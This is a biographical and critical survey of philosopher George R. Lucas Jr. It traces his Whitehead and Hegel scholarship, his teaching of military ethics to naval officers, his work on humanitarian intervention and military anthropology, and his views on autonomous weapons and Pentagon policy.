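# George R. Lucas Jr.: from process philosophy to military ethics

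## Who is George Lucas, and what did he argue about Whitehead?

George R. Lucas Jr. (born 1949) is an American philosopher who has written on the metaphysics of Alfred North Whitehead and on the ethics of war. He is professor emeritus at the US Naval Academy and the Naval Postgraduate School. People who study military technology read his work on armed robots, cyber conflict and other new weapons, but he first became known as a Whitehead scholar and remains one.

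Military ethics is the study of what soldiers, commanders and states may do in preparing for war and waging it. Much of it draws on the just war tradition, the body of moral thought on when a state may begin a war and how it may fight one. The law of armed conflict is narrower and covers only the international rules on conduct in war. It requires a commander who plans to bomb a bridge, for example, to distinguish civilians from combatants and keep the expected harm to nearby civilians in proportion to the military gain. The law applies to both sides, regardless of which had good reason to fight.

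Lucas trained first as a physicist, graduating from the College of William and Mary in 1971. His research in intermediate-energy particle physics won a Sigma Xi award that year and appeared in *The Physical Review* in 1973, according to Penn Law's biographical note *George R. Lucas, Jr*. He began graduate work in physics at Northwestern University but soon changed direction, according to Jacob Sandstrom's profile for the honour society Phi Beta Kappa, and received a doctorate in philosophy in 1978. Sandstrom doesn't mention that Lucas also attended a seminary. Lucas says he spent several years studying Whitehead's thought, first there and then in graduate seminars. So he read Whitehead in a theological school before he read him in a philosophy department, and much of his later writing tries to reclaim Whitehead from theologians.

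### What process philosophy is

Whitehead (1861–1947) was an English mathematician who wrote *Principia Mathematica* with Bertrand Russell and moved to Harvard in the 1920s, where he developed an elaborate metaphysical system. Philosophers classify it as process philosophy, the view that reality consists of events and becoming rather than lasting substances.

In *Muddleheadedness and Simplemindedness*, Lucas (1988) quotes Russell's image of a symphony to show how close Russell had come to his old collaborator Whitehead, whose followers use the same comparison. A symphony consists of notes that each last only a moment. A listener can group the trombone's notes together as "the trombone part", but nothing in it persists from the first bar to the last. Process philosophers hold that the same is true of the trombone itself and its player.

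Whitehead called the "notes" actual entities, or actual occasions. Each is a very brief event that takes in the influence of earlier events, draws them together into something new, and then becomes material for later events. He called the drawing-together concrescence. In his view, the things we ordinarily treat as lasting, such as stones and people, are "societies" of these events, each held together by a form that one event passes on to the next.

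### The quarrel over Hegel

In the mid-1970s Lucas wrote a paper called "Organism and Teleology" about the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the concept of God alone. The American philosopher Charles Hartshorne had revived the argument, and Lucas wanted to join Hartshorne's proof to Whitehead's more cautious account of God, which starts from experience. He used the philosophy of the German idealist G. W. F. Hegel to connect the two.

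He sent the paper to *Process Studies*, then a young journal, and about three weeks later received four single-spaced pages from its founding editor, Lewis Ford, who disagreed with all of it. Lucas (1998), in *Lewis S. Ford*, remembers being furious. As Lucas understood him, Ford thought nobody could demonstrate any connection between Hegel and either Whitehead or Hartshorne, and since this was an objection in principle, no better reading of a text could answer it. Lucas set out to prove him wrong, and the attempt became his dissertation. Ford helped with it, though he resisted every move, and introduced Lucas to George Kline of Bryn Mawr, who had already written on the connection. This is Lucas's own account, written some twenty years later for an issue of the journal honouring Ford, and Ford's four pages of detailed commentary may well have contained more than an objection in principle.

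The dissertation became a book, *Two Views of Freedom in Process Thought* (1979). Joseph Bracken, a Jesuit theologian, gives a careful account of it in *Spirit and Society* (1986). He describes the two views roughly as follows.

Whitehead attributed freedom to the most basic constituents of reality, which he called actual entities. Each inherits a past it did not choose but determines for itself how to unite that past into a new event, and this self-making is its freedom. On Lucas's reading, Whitehead's special contribution was to make self-determination a necessary feature of everything actual, from God down to the most trivial event in empty space. The philosopher Edward Pols had objected that such freedom is empty, because God gives each event its initial aim and the abstract forms it draws on already stand in fixed relations to one another, so the outcome seems to come from outside the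 event. Lucas defended Whitehead on both points and extended the account to persons. He argued that a self is a series of events, each of which takes over a form from the one before and aligns its aim with those of its predecessors. On this view, consciousness is the organising activity that the series carries on, and no unchanging subject underlies it.

Hegel finds the freedom of self-creation in the growth of minds and institutions, whereas Whitehead finds it in the smallest event. Hegel's central notion is Spirit (*Geist*), whose "substance is freedom". Lucas explains Spirit as a way of expressing how a whole, such as a family, a church or humanity, goes beyond the sum of its members. Spirit makes itself actual in individual minds, in communities with their moral and political institutions, and finally in art, religion and philosophy.

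Lucas replied to Ford that these are two versions of one idea. He argued that Hegel's Spirit matches what Whitehead calls Creativity, because each is a principle of activity that exists only in its concrete instances. He also paired Hegel's dialectic with Whitehead's concrescence, and Hegel's Concept (the inner pattern by which Spirit develops) with Whitehead's Principle of Concretion. He concluded that Hegel and Whitehead represent "two schools or variations of one tradition of process philosophy".

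Lucas had shown a likeness in structure, but whether that settles the quarrel depends on what counts as a connection. Clark Butler, who reviewed *Two Views of Freedom in Process Thought* in 1981, complained that likenesses are easy to find if the translation is loose. He had a point, because late in the book Lucas uses Hegel's Concept again, this time as the counterpart of Whitehead's "subjective aim", the purpose that guides a single event. Bracken accepted the main conclusion but thought Lucas had compared the wrong things. He argued that Spirit should be compared with Whitehead's society, because Hegel reasons from large organisms and communities, and nobody ever experiences a single actual entity. He foresaw the objection that actual entities are basic in Whitehead's system and societies derivative, and answered that a consistently organic view of the world needs both to be basic.

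As for Ford, Lucas wrote in 1998 that he may have convinced him in the end, "but I'm not entirely sure!"

Lucas continued to compare Hegel and Whitehead. In June 1984 he brought European and American scholars together at Fordham University, and he edited their papers as *Hegel and Whitehead* (1986). The contributors did not all share his view. Errol Harris held that the two philosophers say essentially the same thing in different vocabularies, while Klaus Hartmann judged Hegel's kind of explanation more successful and Ivor Leclerc preferred Whitehead's.

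### Evolution and the question of influence

Lucas had earlier argued from similarities between Whitehead and Hegel, but in *Evolutionist Theories and Whitehead's Philosophy* (1985) he criticized others for arguing from similarity. Historians habitually grouped Whitehead with Henri Bergson, Samuel Alexander and C. Lloyd Morgan, who had all made evolution the key to reality, and assumed that he had learned from them. Lucas argues that evolutionist theories play no significant role in Whitehead's metaphysics, and that Whitehead's major works contain no evidence of significant influence from these older systems.

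Lucas's argument depends on a distinction between evolutionist theories and evolutionary cosmologies. An evolutionist theory, such as Darwin's or Lamarck's, explains why species or landforms change. An evolutionary cosmology extends such a theory beyond biology or geology to everything, as Herbert Spencer did when he applied "evolution" to psychology, sociology, ethics and politics. Lucas was open about wanting to clear Whitehead of "guilt by association" with such cosmologies, which analytic philosophers regarded as relics of nineteenth-century speculation.

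Lucas looked for evolution in the works where it ought to appear if it mattered to Whitehead. *The Concept of Nature* (1920) does not refer to it. Neither do the Chicago lectures of 1933, *Nature and Life*, although their subject, the continuity of mind with the rest of nature, was close to Morgan's and Alexander's main concern. *Adventures of Ideas* (1933) does not mention it either. In *Process and Reality* (1929), his chief work, Whitehead never mentions Morgan, refers to Alexander only briefly, and cites Bergson several times on intuition and experience but never for his account of evolution. His remarks there about "upward evolution" are so vague that a reader cannot tell which theory he has in mind.

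Some passages are harder for Lucas to set aside. In the preface to *Science and the Modern World* (1925), Whitehead calls Morgan's and Alexander's books "very suggestive" and says he is "especially indebted to Alexander's great work". Lucas treats this as politeness, since Morgan's central ideas never reappear in the text. In one sentence of *Process and Reality*, Whitehead connects his notion of "multiple contrasts" to "the doctrine of emergent evolution", the view that evolution sometimes produces wholly new qualities. Lucas concedes only that Whitehead may have been trying to ground Morgan's idea in his own system.

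Lucas also considers the notes that the Harvard philosopher William Ernest Hocking took at Whitehead's lectures in 1924–25. On 14 May 1925 Hocking wrote that Whitehead was following much the same line as Morgan and Alexander. Lucas replies that this was Hocking's own remark, and that Whitehead seems to have spent much of the lecture criticising Alexander's idea of emergence as too muddled to explain anything.

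Lucas names Whitehead's *The Function of Reason* (1929) as the most serious challenge to his case, because it opens with the question of why evolution has tended upward. But only the first few pages and the second-to-last page deal with evolution. Whitehead spends the rest on culture and on how theory and practical technique came to benefit each other.

Most of this is an argument from silence, which is weak evidence about a writer who cites as casually as Whitehead. Lucas also makes too little of Whitehead's stated debt to Alexander. The better argument is that Whitehead and Morgan held different theories of emergence, even if their vocabulary was similar. Morgan thought mind was an emergent that nothing earlier could explain, whereas Whitehead thought it was a high-grade organisation of the feeling that every event already has.

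Lucas's conclusion is milder than his thesis sounds. He calls Whitehead "post-evolutionary" and grants that Whitehead took evolutionist theories for granted and that his way of philosophising would have been inconceivable without them. Lucas argues that the science that shaped Whitehead's system was mathematical physics, above all relativity and to a lesser degree quantum mechanics. As a former physicist, Lucas was well placed to see this side of Whitehead, though his background does not make him wrong.

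### *The Rehabilitation of Whitehead*

Lucas wanted to do more than separate Whitehead from discrediting associations. In *The Rehabilitation of Whitehead* (1989), published when Lucas was teaching at Clemson University, he also tried to connect Whitehead with analytic philosophy, which was based on logic and the close study of language and dominated American philosophy departments. He argued that Whitehead belonged to the same philosophical world as Russell and had worked out by the 1930s ideas that analytic philosophers were only then reaching.

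The book moves from history to current debate. Lucas compares Whitehead with the evolutionary cosmologies, Kant, Hegel and Russell in turn. He also criticizes Whitehead, and one part of the Kant chapter is titled "The Misappropriation of Kant". In the chapter on analytic philosophy, Lucas uses the titles of famous books by Thomas Kuhn, Karl Popper and Richard Rorty as headings, and finds similarities to each in Whitehead. Later chapters discuss freedom and personal identity, then relativity, quantum mechanics and the physicist David Bohm.

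The 1988 article on Russell illustrates the method well because Lucas works through a single problem in it. David Hume had argued that nobody ever observes one thing causing another. We see one billiard ball move, then the second, and supply the causal connection ourselves. Whitehead replied that Hume had studied the wrong kind of perception. Hume examined sharp patches of colour and sound, which Whitehead called "presentational immediacy" and considered a late and selective product. Beneath them, Whitehead held, lies a dimmer awareness of the past acting on us, chiefly through the body, which he called "causal efficacy". Lucas argues that if Whitehead is right, it is unsurprising that causes are missing from the first kind of perception, since the mind has already removed them. He thought this was the only answer to Hume that is faithful to experience.

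Lucas also pointed out that Whitehead accepted relativity but sometimes wrote as if many events share one well-defined present, which relativity does not allow.

Lucas's other piece of evidence is Russell's own development. By 1959 Russell held that the basic entities are overlapping events, that physical objects are constructions out of them, and that a mind is a collection of events linked by memory. Lucas agreed with the scholar Paul Kuntz that Russell could count as a process philosopher, but denied that Russell's system corresponds point by point to Whitehead's. His argument corrected the picture held by readers who saw Russell as the champion of analysis and Whitehead as a mystic.

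A weakness of this method is that anyone who looks for forerunners will find them if they ignore the differences. For example, Whitehead and Rorty both denied that philosophy can reach final foundations. But Rorty concluded that philosophers should give up metaphysics, while Whitehead concluded that they should keep building systems and treat them as hypotheses. They therefore disagreed about whether systematic metaphysics has a future, the question that mattered most to Lucas.

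Reviewers praised the book. The notice in the *Review of Metaphysics*, *The Rehabilitation of Whitehead [Book Review]* (1990), credited Lucas with placing Whitehead in the mainstream of the century's thought, showing what Whitehead did and did not borrow from the tradition, and bringing readers up to date on process philosophy. Kline praised the book's originality on the publisher's behalf, but he already knew Lucas and had helped with the dissertation.

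The harder test for the book was whether analytic philosophers would start reading Whitehead. Seven years after it appeared, Lucas still called the rehabilitation "proposed" in the subtitle of *The Seventh Seal: On the Fate of Whitehead's Proposed Rehabilitation* (1996), published in *Process Studies*. Two years later, in his tribute to Ford, he complained that most philosophers still could not think of Whitehead apart from Hartshorne.

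### Whitehead without Hartshorne

Hartshorne (1897–2000) was Whitehead's most prolific interpreter, and he used process ideas to defend a God who is necessary in some respects and changing in others. Many readers equated this theology with process philosophy. Lucas recalls that the early masthead of *Process Studies* defined the field as running from Whitehead to Hartshorne and his followers.

Lucas had historical grounds for distinguishing Hartshorne's philosophy from Whitehead's. Ladd Sessions, another scholar, had found the essentials of Hartshorne's later philosophy already present in his doctoral dissertation, with no sign of Whitehead's direct influence. Hartshorne had his own sources, among them a tradition of idealism centred on persons and, later, the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. Lucas argued that Hartshorne, by presenting his thought as a conversation with Whitehead, had hidden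 his own originality and changed how Whitehead's appeared. Ford's work also supported the distinction. He had compared the two philosophers point by point and sided with Whitehead on most points.

Lucas held, with Victor Lowe and Donald Sherburne, that belief in God "was not an essential component of Whitehead's thought", and that process metaphysics does not depend on it. Setting aside Hartshorne's ideas is not enough to defend this view, because Whitehead himself gave God functions in *Process and Reality*, such as supplying each event with its initial aim. Anyone who wants the system without God has to show that something else can perform those functions. In the tribute, Lucas relies on Sherburne for this argument instead of making it himself.

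This was very different from "Organism and Teleology", in which Lucas had tried to complete a proof of God's existence. It also had a practical side, since an analytic philosopher with no interest in theology might still want a theory of causation or personal identity.

Lucas still admired Hartshorne. Donald Viney (2001), in *Philosophy After Hartshorne*, reports that Lucas gave an admiring address for Hartshorne's centenary, in which he noted that other philosophers cited Hartshorne about as often as they cited Wittgenstein or Heidegger. Viney grants that Hartshorne's influence drove some scholars to try to reclaim Whitehead from him, but says Hartshorne deserves thanks for explaining Whitehead in largely non-technical language, which kept Whitehead from being left to specialists. Whitehead may well have fewer readers if interpreters keep strictly to his text.

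### The edition and the later work

Lucas continued his work in process philosophy after he began publishing heavily on military ethics around 2001. He edited the philosophy series of the State University of New York Press for 18 years and kept writing for *Process Studies*, where *On the Trail of Whitehead* (2017) returned to how Whitehead's metaphysics developed between 1925 and 1929.

Lucas's largest undertaking on Whitehead was the critical edition of his complete works, published and unpublished. The Whitehead Research Project's *Press Release 9-11-10* (2010) announced that Whitehead's estate had given permission and named Lucas as General Editor. A second announcement, *Press Release 7-16-13* (2013), shows that he was running the edition while affiliated with the Naval Postgraduate School, a military graduate school.

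Ford had reconstructed the development of Whitehead's thought almost entirely without archival papers, by looking for seams in the published books. In 1985, Lucas relied on Hocking's notes for a single year, 1924–25. The first volume of Whitehead's Harvard lectures, published in 2017, provides a fuller record of that year, so readers can now check Lucas's account of what Whitehead said about Alexander and emergence. Lucas co-edited the second volume, for 1925–27, with Brian Henning and Joseph Petek. Reviewing it in *Process Studies*, Segall (2025) expected such volumes to continue to appeal mainly to the most devoted scholars but thought they would help everyone who interprets the published works.

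Lucas retired as General Editor after ten years. Henning and Petek (2025) report in *Critical Edition of Whitehead 2025 year-end update* that four volumes are in print and thirteen remain, which they expect to take at least another decade.

In 2016 Lucas was president of the Metaphysical Society of America, which lists his presidential address as "Anaximander and the Ordering of Time". The phrase "the ordering of time" comes from the one surviving fragment by Anaximander, a Greek thinker of the sixth century BC, about how things arise and perish. Lucas used it again as the title of his book *The Ordering of Time* (2020), in which he asks what the history of philosophy is a history of, and whether studying it is itself a source of philosophical insight. He had touched on the matter in 1988, when he ended his article on Russell with W. V. Quine's gibe that historians of philosophy classify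 other people's ideas because they have none themselves. The book won the society's J. N. Findlay prize in 2023. Lucas has since become the A. N. Whitehead Visiting Professor at Southern Illinois University in Carbondale, where he also directs the archives of the Center for Process Studies.

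## How did he come to teach ethics to military officers?

Lucas worked for a peace institute before he worked for the Navy. In 1975, three years before he finished his doctorate, he interviewed the social ethicist Joseph Fletcher for *The Christian Century* about whether rich countries should ration famine relief as doctors ration care after a disaster. The byline of the interview, *Famine and Global Policy* (1975), lists him as a research associate at the Peace Institute of Garrett-Evangelical Theological Seminary in Evanston, Illinois. The website that republished the interview gives the same description beside his 1985 article on Whitehead and evolution, probably because it reused an old author's note.

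Lucas seems to have been in California by the mid-1980s, since the publisher of *Hegel and Whitehead* (1986) introduced him as associate professor and chairman of philosophy at Santa Clara. By 1989 he was at Clemson. He also taught at Randolph-Macon College, Emory, Georgetown and Notre Dame, and abroad at Leuven and the French military academy, Saint-Cyr, according to Penn Law, which gives no dates. Sandstrom says, also without dates, that he was for a time a senior administrator in the research and fellowships divisions of the National Endowment for the Humanities, the federal agency that funds scholarship in those fields.

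His biographers also don't say when he joined the Naval Academy, but he was working with its philosophers by 1997, when he was one of five editors of a reader called *Ethics for Military Leaders*. He became professor of philosophy at the Academy, associate chair of the Department of Leadership, Ethics and Law, and Distinguished Chair in Ethics, a post he held in 2009. By 2013 he had moved to the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, where he became professor of ethics and public policy.

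After retiring, he spent a year as Stockdale Chair of Ethics at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, and then became a visiting scholar at Case Western Reserve University. Both posts date from the second half of the 2010s, since Sandstrom's profile describes the first as finished and the second as current, and calls a 2016 book his latest. Around 2015 he was president of the original chapter of the International Society for Military Ethics, according to an author's note at the bookseller BiggerBooks.

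PRIO's *George Lucas* lists him as a research associate at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, and the Academy's *Stockdale Center Staff* lists him as a senior fellow. He is professor emeritus at Annapolis and Monterey, though Carnegie Council's outdated *George R Lucas* still lists him as a serving professor at both.

### Why military ethics?

Sandstrom writes that Lucas studied during the Vietnam War and that his curiosity led him to specialise in military ethics, but he doesn't quote Lucas saying so. The dates only weakly support this explanation, since Lucas was a student during the war but was still publishing mainly on metaphysics at the end of the 1980s.

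In the profile, Lucas himself talks about broad education. He says he "had no inkling while studying physics and mathematics" that he would work in history, philosophy and public policy, and he credits William and Mary's course requirements with making the move possible. The war may still have influenced him later, but he doesn't sound like someone who chose his subject as a student.

Lucas also believes that citizens who entrust deadly force to soldiers owe them the most demanding education available, and he calls preparing people to "serve, protect, and lead the State" the primary task of the liberal arts. These beliefs explain why he values teaching officers, but not how he came to do it. The famine interview is better evidence of an early interest in public moral questions, though not in war. A simpler explanation may be that the Naval Academy started looking for philosophers in the 1990s.

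### The Naval Academy's ethics programme

In December 1992 a midshipman apparently obtained the master copy of an electrical engineering exam at least three days before the class sat it. Academy sources said students sold copies in the dormitory, according to *5 Things to Know About the Naval Academy Cheating Scandal* (2025). Investigators eventually implicated 133 midshipmen, about 15 per cent of the class, and the Academy expelled nearly 30. Bray, a retired Navy captain, gives these figures in *What I Have Learned Teaching Ethics to Midshipmen*, an account of the ethics course that followed.

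The Academy began a character development programme in 1994 and then set up a chair in ethics. Religion News Service (1997) reported that William Brehm and Ernst Volgenau, who headed an information technology company, gave $1.5 million to endow it. Brehm said that many midshipmen "have to be taught the difference between right and wrong". The Los Angeles Times' *Think Tank to Develop Military Ethics Training* reported that the Academy founded a Center for the Study of Professional Military Ethics in 1998, also with private money, after allegations of sexual harassment and several criminal charges against midshipmen.

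The centre is now called the Stockdale Center, after Vice Admiral James B. Stockdale, a prisoner of war in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973. Stockdale credited the Stoic philosopher Epictetus with giving him the strength to endure captivity, and by 2000 midshipmen were reading Epictetus alongside Stockdale's own account. The U.S. Naval Academy's *Strategic Initiative* lists conferences, resident fellowships, case studies and a series called "Ethics at the Movies" among the centre's early programmes. The centre also helps the Academy's superintendent coordinate its leadership, character and ethics programmes, according to the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership's *2023-2024 Impact Report*.

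The chair's duties have changed over time. Its first holder, Nancy Sherman, a Georgetown scholar of Aristotle and Kant, gave the Monday lecture in the required course and advised the superintendent. The U.S. Naval Academy's *Distinguished Chair of Ethics*, a job notice from 2025, gives research a larger role. The holder meets visiting fellows every week, publishes on military ethics, and writes case studies and other material for the core course. Donors still pay for the post, and the initial appointment lasts three years. Lucas held the chair after Sherman and before the 2025 notice, so his duties may have differed from both descriptions.

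It is debatable whether a philosophy course was the right response to cheating. Bray argues that the course is meant to prepare midshipmen for decisions in which the right choice is unclear, not to stop them cheating in exams, which they should already know is wrong. In December 2021 another scandal, over a physics final, implicated 105 second-year midshipmen, about half of whom were taking the ethics course. Bray doesn't think this counts against the course. That is fair if the course has the aim he describes, but that aim is hard to reconcile with Brehm's reason for paying for the chair. Bray also concedes that nobody has studied whether graduates make better decisions in combat because of the course.

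### Teaching from cases

Midshipmen take the course in their second year, before they commit to at least five years' service as officers. A philosopher lectures on Monday, and officers lead the week's other two classes. In *Why We Teach Leadership and Ethics* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2000), the department's chairman, Captain Clemente, explained that the officers had to hold at least the rank of commander or lieutenant colonel. The midshipmen read Aristotle, Aquinas, Mill and Rawls, then test the theories on military cases. Clemente thought theory was "hollow" without practice, and that practicing without theory was at best risky.

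Lucas and Captain Rick Rubel edited the textbook *Ethics and the Military Profession* and its companion, *Case Studies in Military Ethics*, both published in 2004. Rubel had spent 30 years as a naval officer, and in 2002 he became the Naval Academy's first Distinguished Military Professor of Ethics, according to the Academy's *CAPT Rick Rubel, USN*. The Naval and Air Force Academies adopted the books, as did naval officer training units at more than 57 colleges, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Past Visitors to the Department*.

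Most of the cases in Rubel's *Case Studies In Ethics For Military Leaders* (2011), a later edition of the casebook, come from people who had served in the military. Rubel wrote many of them. A midshipman contributed a case about a missing flashlight, and the editors included part of Melville's *Billy Budd*. Lucas wrote the preface and a case on Rwanda, and edited one on Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who landed between American soldiers and the villagers they were killing at My Lai in 1968.

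The Thompson case shows how the method works. Students read about a warrant officer who sees his own side committing murder and has to decide what he may do about it, perhaps against men who outrank him. Lucas put the sequels to this and several other cases in an appendix, so an instructor can make students commit to an answer before they learn what happened.

The Academy also uses its own scandal as a case study. Before class, midshipmen consider what pressures the students were under and how to judge between two competing codes, the honour code and loyalty to classmates. The U.S. Naval Academy's *Cheating and Falsification* pairs this with a reading that mentions the 2000 crash of an Osprey aircraft that killed 19 Marines, to make the point that dishonesty in the service can have irreversible consequences.

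A drawback of teaching this way is that students know a printed case contains a moral problem, while a busy officer may not notice one. The current course spends its first two weeks on recognising such situations. Bray also describes a group of students he calls "calculators", who want the discussion to give them the right answer to repeat in the exam.

### Serving officers in Monterey

At Annapolis, Lucas taught students who were about twenty and had yet to command anyone. The Naval Postgraduate School mainly teaches mid-career officers, who can discuss their own decisions in class. Its *NS3903 Ethical Theory for Military Officers* starts from the assumption that everybody already has a philosophy, and officers state theirs and identify the ethical theory behind it. The school's *MN3109 Ethics and Moral Development* covers the ethical problems of senior leaders in business and government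 and how the Navy makes policy. The catalogue doesn't name Lucas as the teacher of either course, but the subject of the second is close to his title there, professor of ethics and public policy.

### Force for humanitarian ends

Lucas's first major subject in military ethics was humanitarian intervention, the use of armed force in another country to protect people there from massacre or similar abuse. He published *Perspectives on Humanitarian Military Intervention* in 2001. In an essay for the 2003 collection *Ethics and Foreign Intervention*, he considered whether just war theory fits such operations.

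Modern just war theory mainly concerns states that defend themselves or an ally. A state that sends troops to stop a genocide elsewhere has usually not been attacked. Lucas argued that stretching the old criteria to cover this case doesn't work, because the operation is closer to policing than to war. He proposed new criteria and called them *jus ad pacem*, roughly the right to use force for the sake of peace, by analogy with *jus ad bellum*, the traditional conditions for going to war.

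The comparison with policing also changes how the troops may fight. A commander in war may weigh civilian deaths against military gain, but we don't allow a police officer chasing a gunman through a crowd to reason that way. Lucas concluded that intervening soldiers, like police, must accept greater risk to themselves to uphold the law without breaking it. By that standard, NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo is hard to defend where pilots flew high for their own safety, which made mistakes on the ground more likely.

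According to Lee's (2004) review of *Ethics and Foreign Intervention*, the contributors roughly agreed that intervention is justified only occasionally, as in the case of genocide. The most serious worry he reports is that major powers will use humanitarian language to disguise the pursuit of their own interests. Richard Miller, another contributor, therefore wanted the public rules to be stricter than morality alone would require. Lucas's position partly addresses the worry, because a state looking for a pretext gains less from a permission that obliges its soldiers to run extra risks, though a state with selfish motives could still fight by the rules.

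Another weakness of the police analogy is that police answer to courts and to the public they serve, whereas a foreign army doesn't answer to the people it has come to protect. This matters more the longer the army stays. C. A. J. Coady, also writing in the collection, pointed out that a quick rescue leaves the causes of the crisis in place, while a long occupation brings back the problems of colonialism.

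Lucas brought the subject of intervention into the classroom with his Rwanda case, and the U.S. Naval Academy's course still uses the genocide there. In the Academy's *jus in bello intervention*, midshipmen consider whether a nation that can help must help. That is a harder question than whether it may help, because a duty to intervene would require a government to risk its soldiers' lives for strangers.

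### *Anthropologists in Arms*

Around 2006 the US Army began developing the Human Terrain System, which sent social scientists to Iraq and Afghanistan to advise troops on local people and customs. Many anthropologists objected. Lucas wrote about the dispute in *Anthropologists in Arms* (2009). Pilon's (2010) review of the book gives a sympathetic account of his argument.

Lucas thought that critics were treating three different activities as one: studying military culture, as other anthropologists study hospitals or villages; teaching languages and regional studies at a military academy; and joining a Human Terrain team in a war zone. In his view, only the last raises serious moral difficulty, and he attributed the condemnation of all three to a general hostility towards the military. Lucas was on the Navy's payroll, but a commission of the American Anthropological Association had drawn a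 similar distinction two years earlier. Its members included David Price, one of the most vocal opponents of the Human Terrain System. Goodman, Price and colleagues (2007) declined to recommend non-engagement and stressed the differences between kinds of work.

Lucas also reexamined the history that critics relied on. In 1919 Franz Boas had accused fellow anthropologists of using science as a cover for spying. Lucas points out that Boas gave no evidence about what they had done, and that the association censured Boas, not the spies. In the 1960s Project Camelot, an Army-funded study of revolution in Latin America, became another symbol of betrayal, although it involved no spying. A plan for Thailand about five years later was much worse and came close to including assassinations, but its sponsors abandoned it early. Lucas concluded that no anthropologist in that affair "actually did anything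 of consequence".

He then argued that scholars may have a duty to help. Doctors and aid workers use their skills to reduce the suffering in wars they oppose, and he saw no reason why social scientists should be different. If they refuse, civilians in the war zone lose most, because they might have been safer had the soldiers understood them better. His argument assumes that cultural knowledge makes armies less destructive. The anthropologist Robert Rubinstein (2011), in *Ethics, Engagement, and Experience*, traces much of the security agencies' interest in his field to the assertion that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan went wrong for lack of such knowledge.

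The strongest objection concerns the people the teams interviewed. A villager questioned by someone who arrives with armed soldiers is hardly free to refuse, and the Army might use the answers to choose targets. The association's executive board made both points in 2007. An anthropologist's first duty is to the people studied, and a researcher working for one side in a war may be unable to fulfill it.

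Lucas agreed that anthropologists must have no part in coercive interrogation or torture, but replied that nobody had produced a concrete case of abuse. This is a weak reply, because the programme was only a few years old and worked in war zones, where villagers had little chance to complain. He made a better, practical suggestion when he endorsed the philosopher Margaret Walker's idea for an "Anthropologists without Borders", an independent organisation whose members could help civilians without joining the Army. This would meet much of the objection, though by endorsing it Lucas also concedes that the critics were right to worry about who employs the researcher.

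That worry had grown in January 2009, when the programme's staff changed from private contractors to Defense Department employees. Pilon notes that this could make them legitimate targets under international law and leave them less free to restrain the military they now belonged to. Some researchers had already been killed, including Paula Loyd, whom a man set on fire during an interview in an Afghan village in 2008. None of those killed was an anthropologist, which supported Lucas's point that the anthropologists' association could not settle the matter for everyone. He wanted a body covering all the social sciences to consider it.

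Pilon's one complaint is that Lucas says nothing about who owns the information. She doubts that a researcher who plans to publish is free to keep quiet if he learns something that affects the unit's safety. But if he has to pass it on, the villagers who spoke to him have even more reason to be afraid.

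## How did he come to write on military robots, and what did he argue?

Lucas's work on military robots grew out of a research group he helped found, the Consortium for Emerging Technologies, Military Operations, and National Security (CETMONS), based at Arizona State University. Its other members in 2010 were the Naval Academy, the Naval Postgraduate School, Case Western Reserve University and California Polytechnic State University. The group spent a year studying robots, nanotechnology, information systems and the biomedical enhancement of soldiers. The year ended with the McCain Conference in Annapolis on 22 and 23 April 2010, according to ASU News' *Garreau to attend McCain Conference at Naval Academy* (2010).

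The Stockdale Center convened the conference and prepared a briefing on it for the heads of the Navy and the Marine Corps, published as Barrett's *Executive Summary and Command Brief* (2010). So this research was meant from the start for people who would buy and command the weapons, as well as for philosophers.

The briefing closed a special issue of the *Journal of Military Ethics*, for which Lucas wrote the introduction, *Postmodern War* (2010). Lucas started from the Italian writer Umberto Eco's prediction, made during the 1991 Gulf War, that warfare would become diffuse and decentralised. He thought robots, enhanced soldiers, nonlethal weapons and cyber attacks were making this happen. He feared they would make force the easiest way to settle a political conflict instead of the last resort. But he hoped they would make force less destructive and help turn wars between states into law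 enforcement by international peacekeepers. This hope builds on his earlier work on humanitarian intervention, which compared soldiers with police.

In the same issue, Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argued for "ethical autonomy" in unmanned systems, while Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argued against letting machines choose whom to kill. Much of what Lucas wrote over the next three years responds to them.

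In Monterey he joined the Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER), which the Navy set up at the Postgraduate School in March 2011. The *FY12 Annual Report* (Englehorn 2012) records that CRUSER had just over 800 members by September 2012 and expected its yearly budget to rise from $200,000 to $5 million. Most of its work was technical, but it also held a symposium on robot ethics and paid for a project on building ethical limits into robots' missions.

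### Technical and moral autonomy

CRUSER's April 2012 newsletter included a short piece by Emmanuel Goffi, a French Air Force captain (CRUSER 2012). Goffi thought the debate on armed robots confused technical autonomy, which is the ability to operate without continuous human control, with moral autonomy, which requires the ability to judge what is right and act on that judgment. Lucas agreed in a reply in the same issue.

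His examples were a cruise missile and his own Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Both carry out their tasks and handle obstacles with very little supervision, so both are technically autonomous. But the missile doesn't change its mission in flight or object to its target, and the Roomba doesn't consider whether to shoot an intruder. Lucas wanted armed machines to keep these limits and work only in "highly scripted" missions, where engineers can specify in advance what the machine may do.

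Lucas blamed both sides for the confusion. Arkin had lectured at Monterey on an "ethical governor", software meant to keep a robot's use of force within the law, and spoke of robots that would be more humane than soldiers. Lucas complained that the critics seemed to imagine the Terminator. He asked only for machines that were safe and reliable and followed instructions written to comply with the law of armed conflict. He wrote that legal compliance is "a far simpler domain of behavior to engineer" than ethics.

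He gave the same answer in a talk at Santa Clara University on 30 September 2013. According to Green, in Viodi's *Robot Morality*, he said "no" when asked whether a machine can have a conscience, and "maybe" when asked whether engineers can design a machine to comply with the laws of war and the demands of morality. *Robot Morality* also quotes him as saying "Machines don't care". He proposed holding a robot to the standard of a newly recruited private, who has to follow the rules of engagement without deciding what they should be.

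### The Pentagon's rules

Lucas also predicted the Pentagon's policy in the 2012 essay, saying it was in its final draft. He expected it to allow only semi-autonomous machines with set missions and human oversight to use lethal force. Fully autonomous machines would carry nonlethal weapons at most and would not be designed to identify targets independently.

The policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, came out on 21 November 2012. According to Green, Lucas was still telling his audience in September 2013 that the rules allowed a robot to be autonomous or lethal, but not both. He was right about the default rules, which reserved most lethal force for semi-autonomous weapons. But the directive also let senior officials approve exceptions after a special review, so it restricted fully autonomous lethal weapons without banning them. In 2023, Breaking Defense reported, a Pentagon official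 said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

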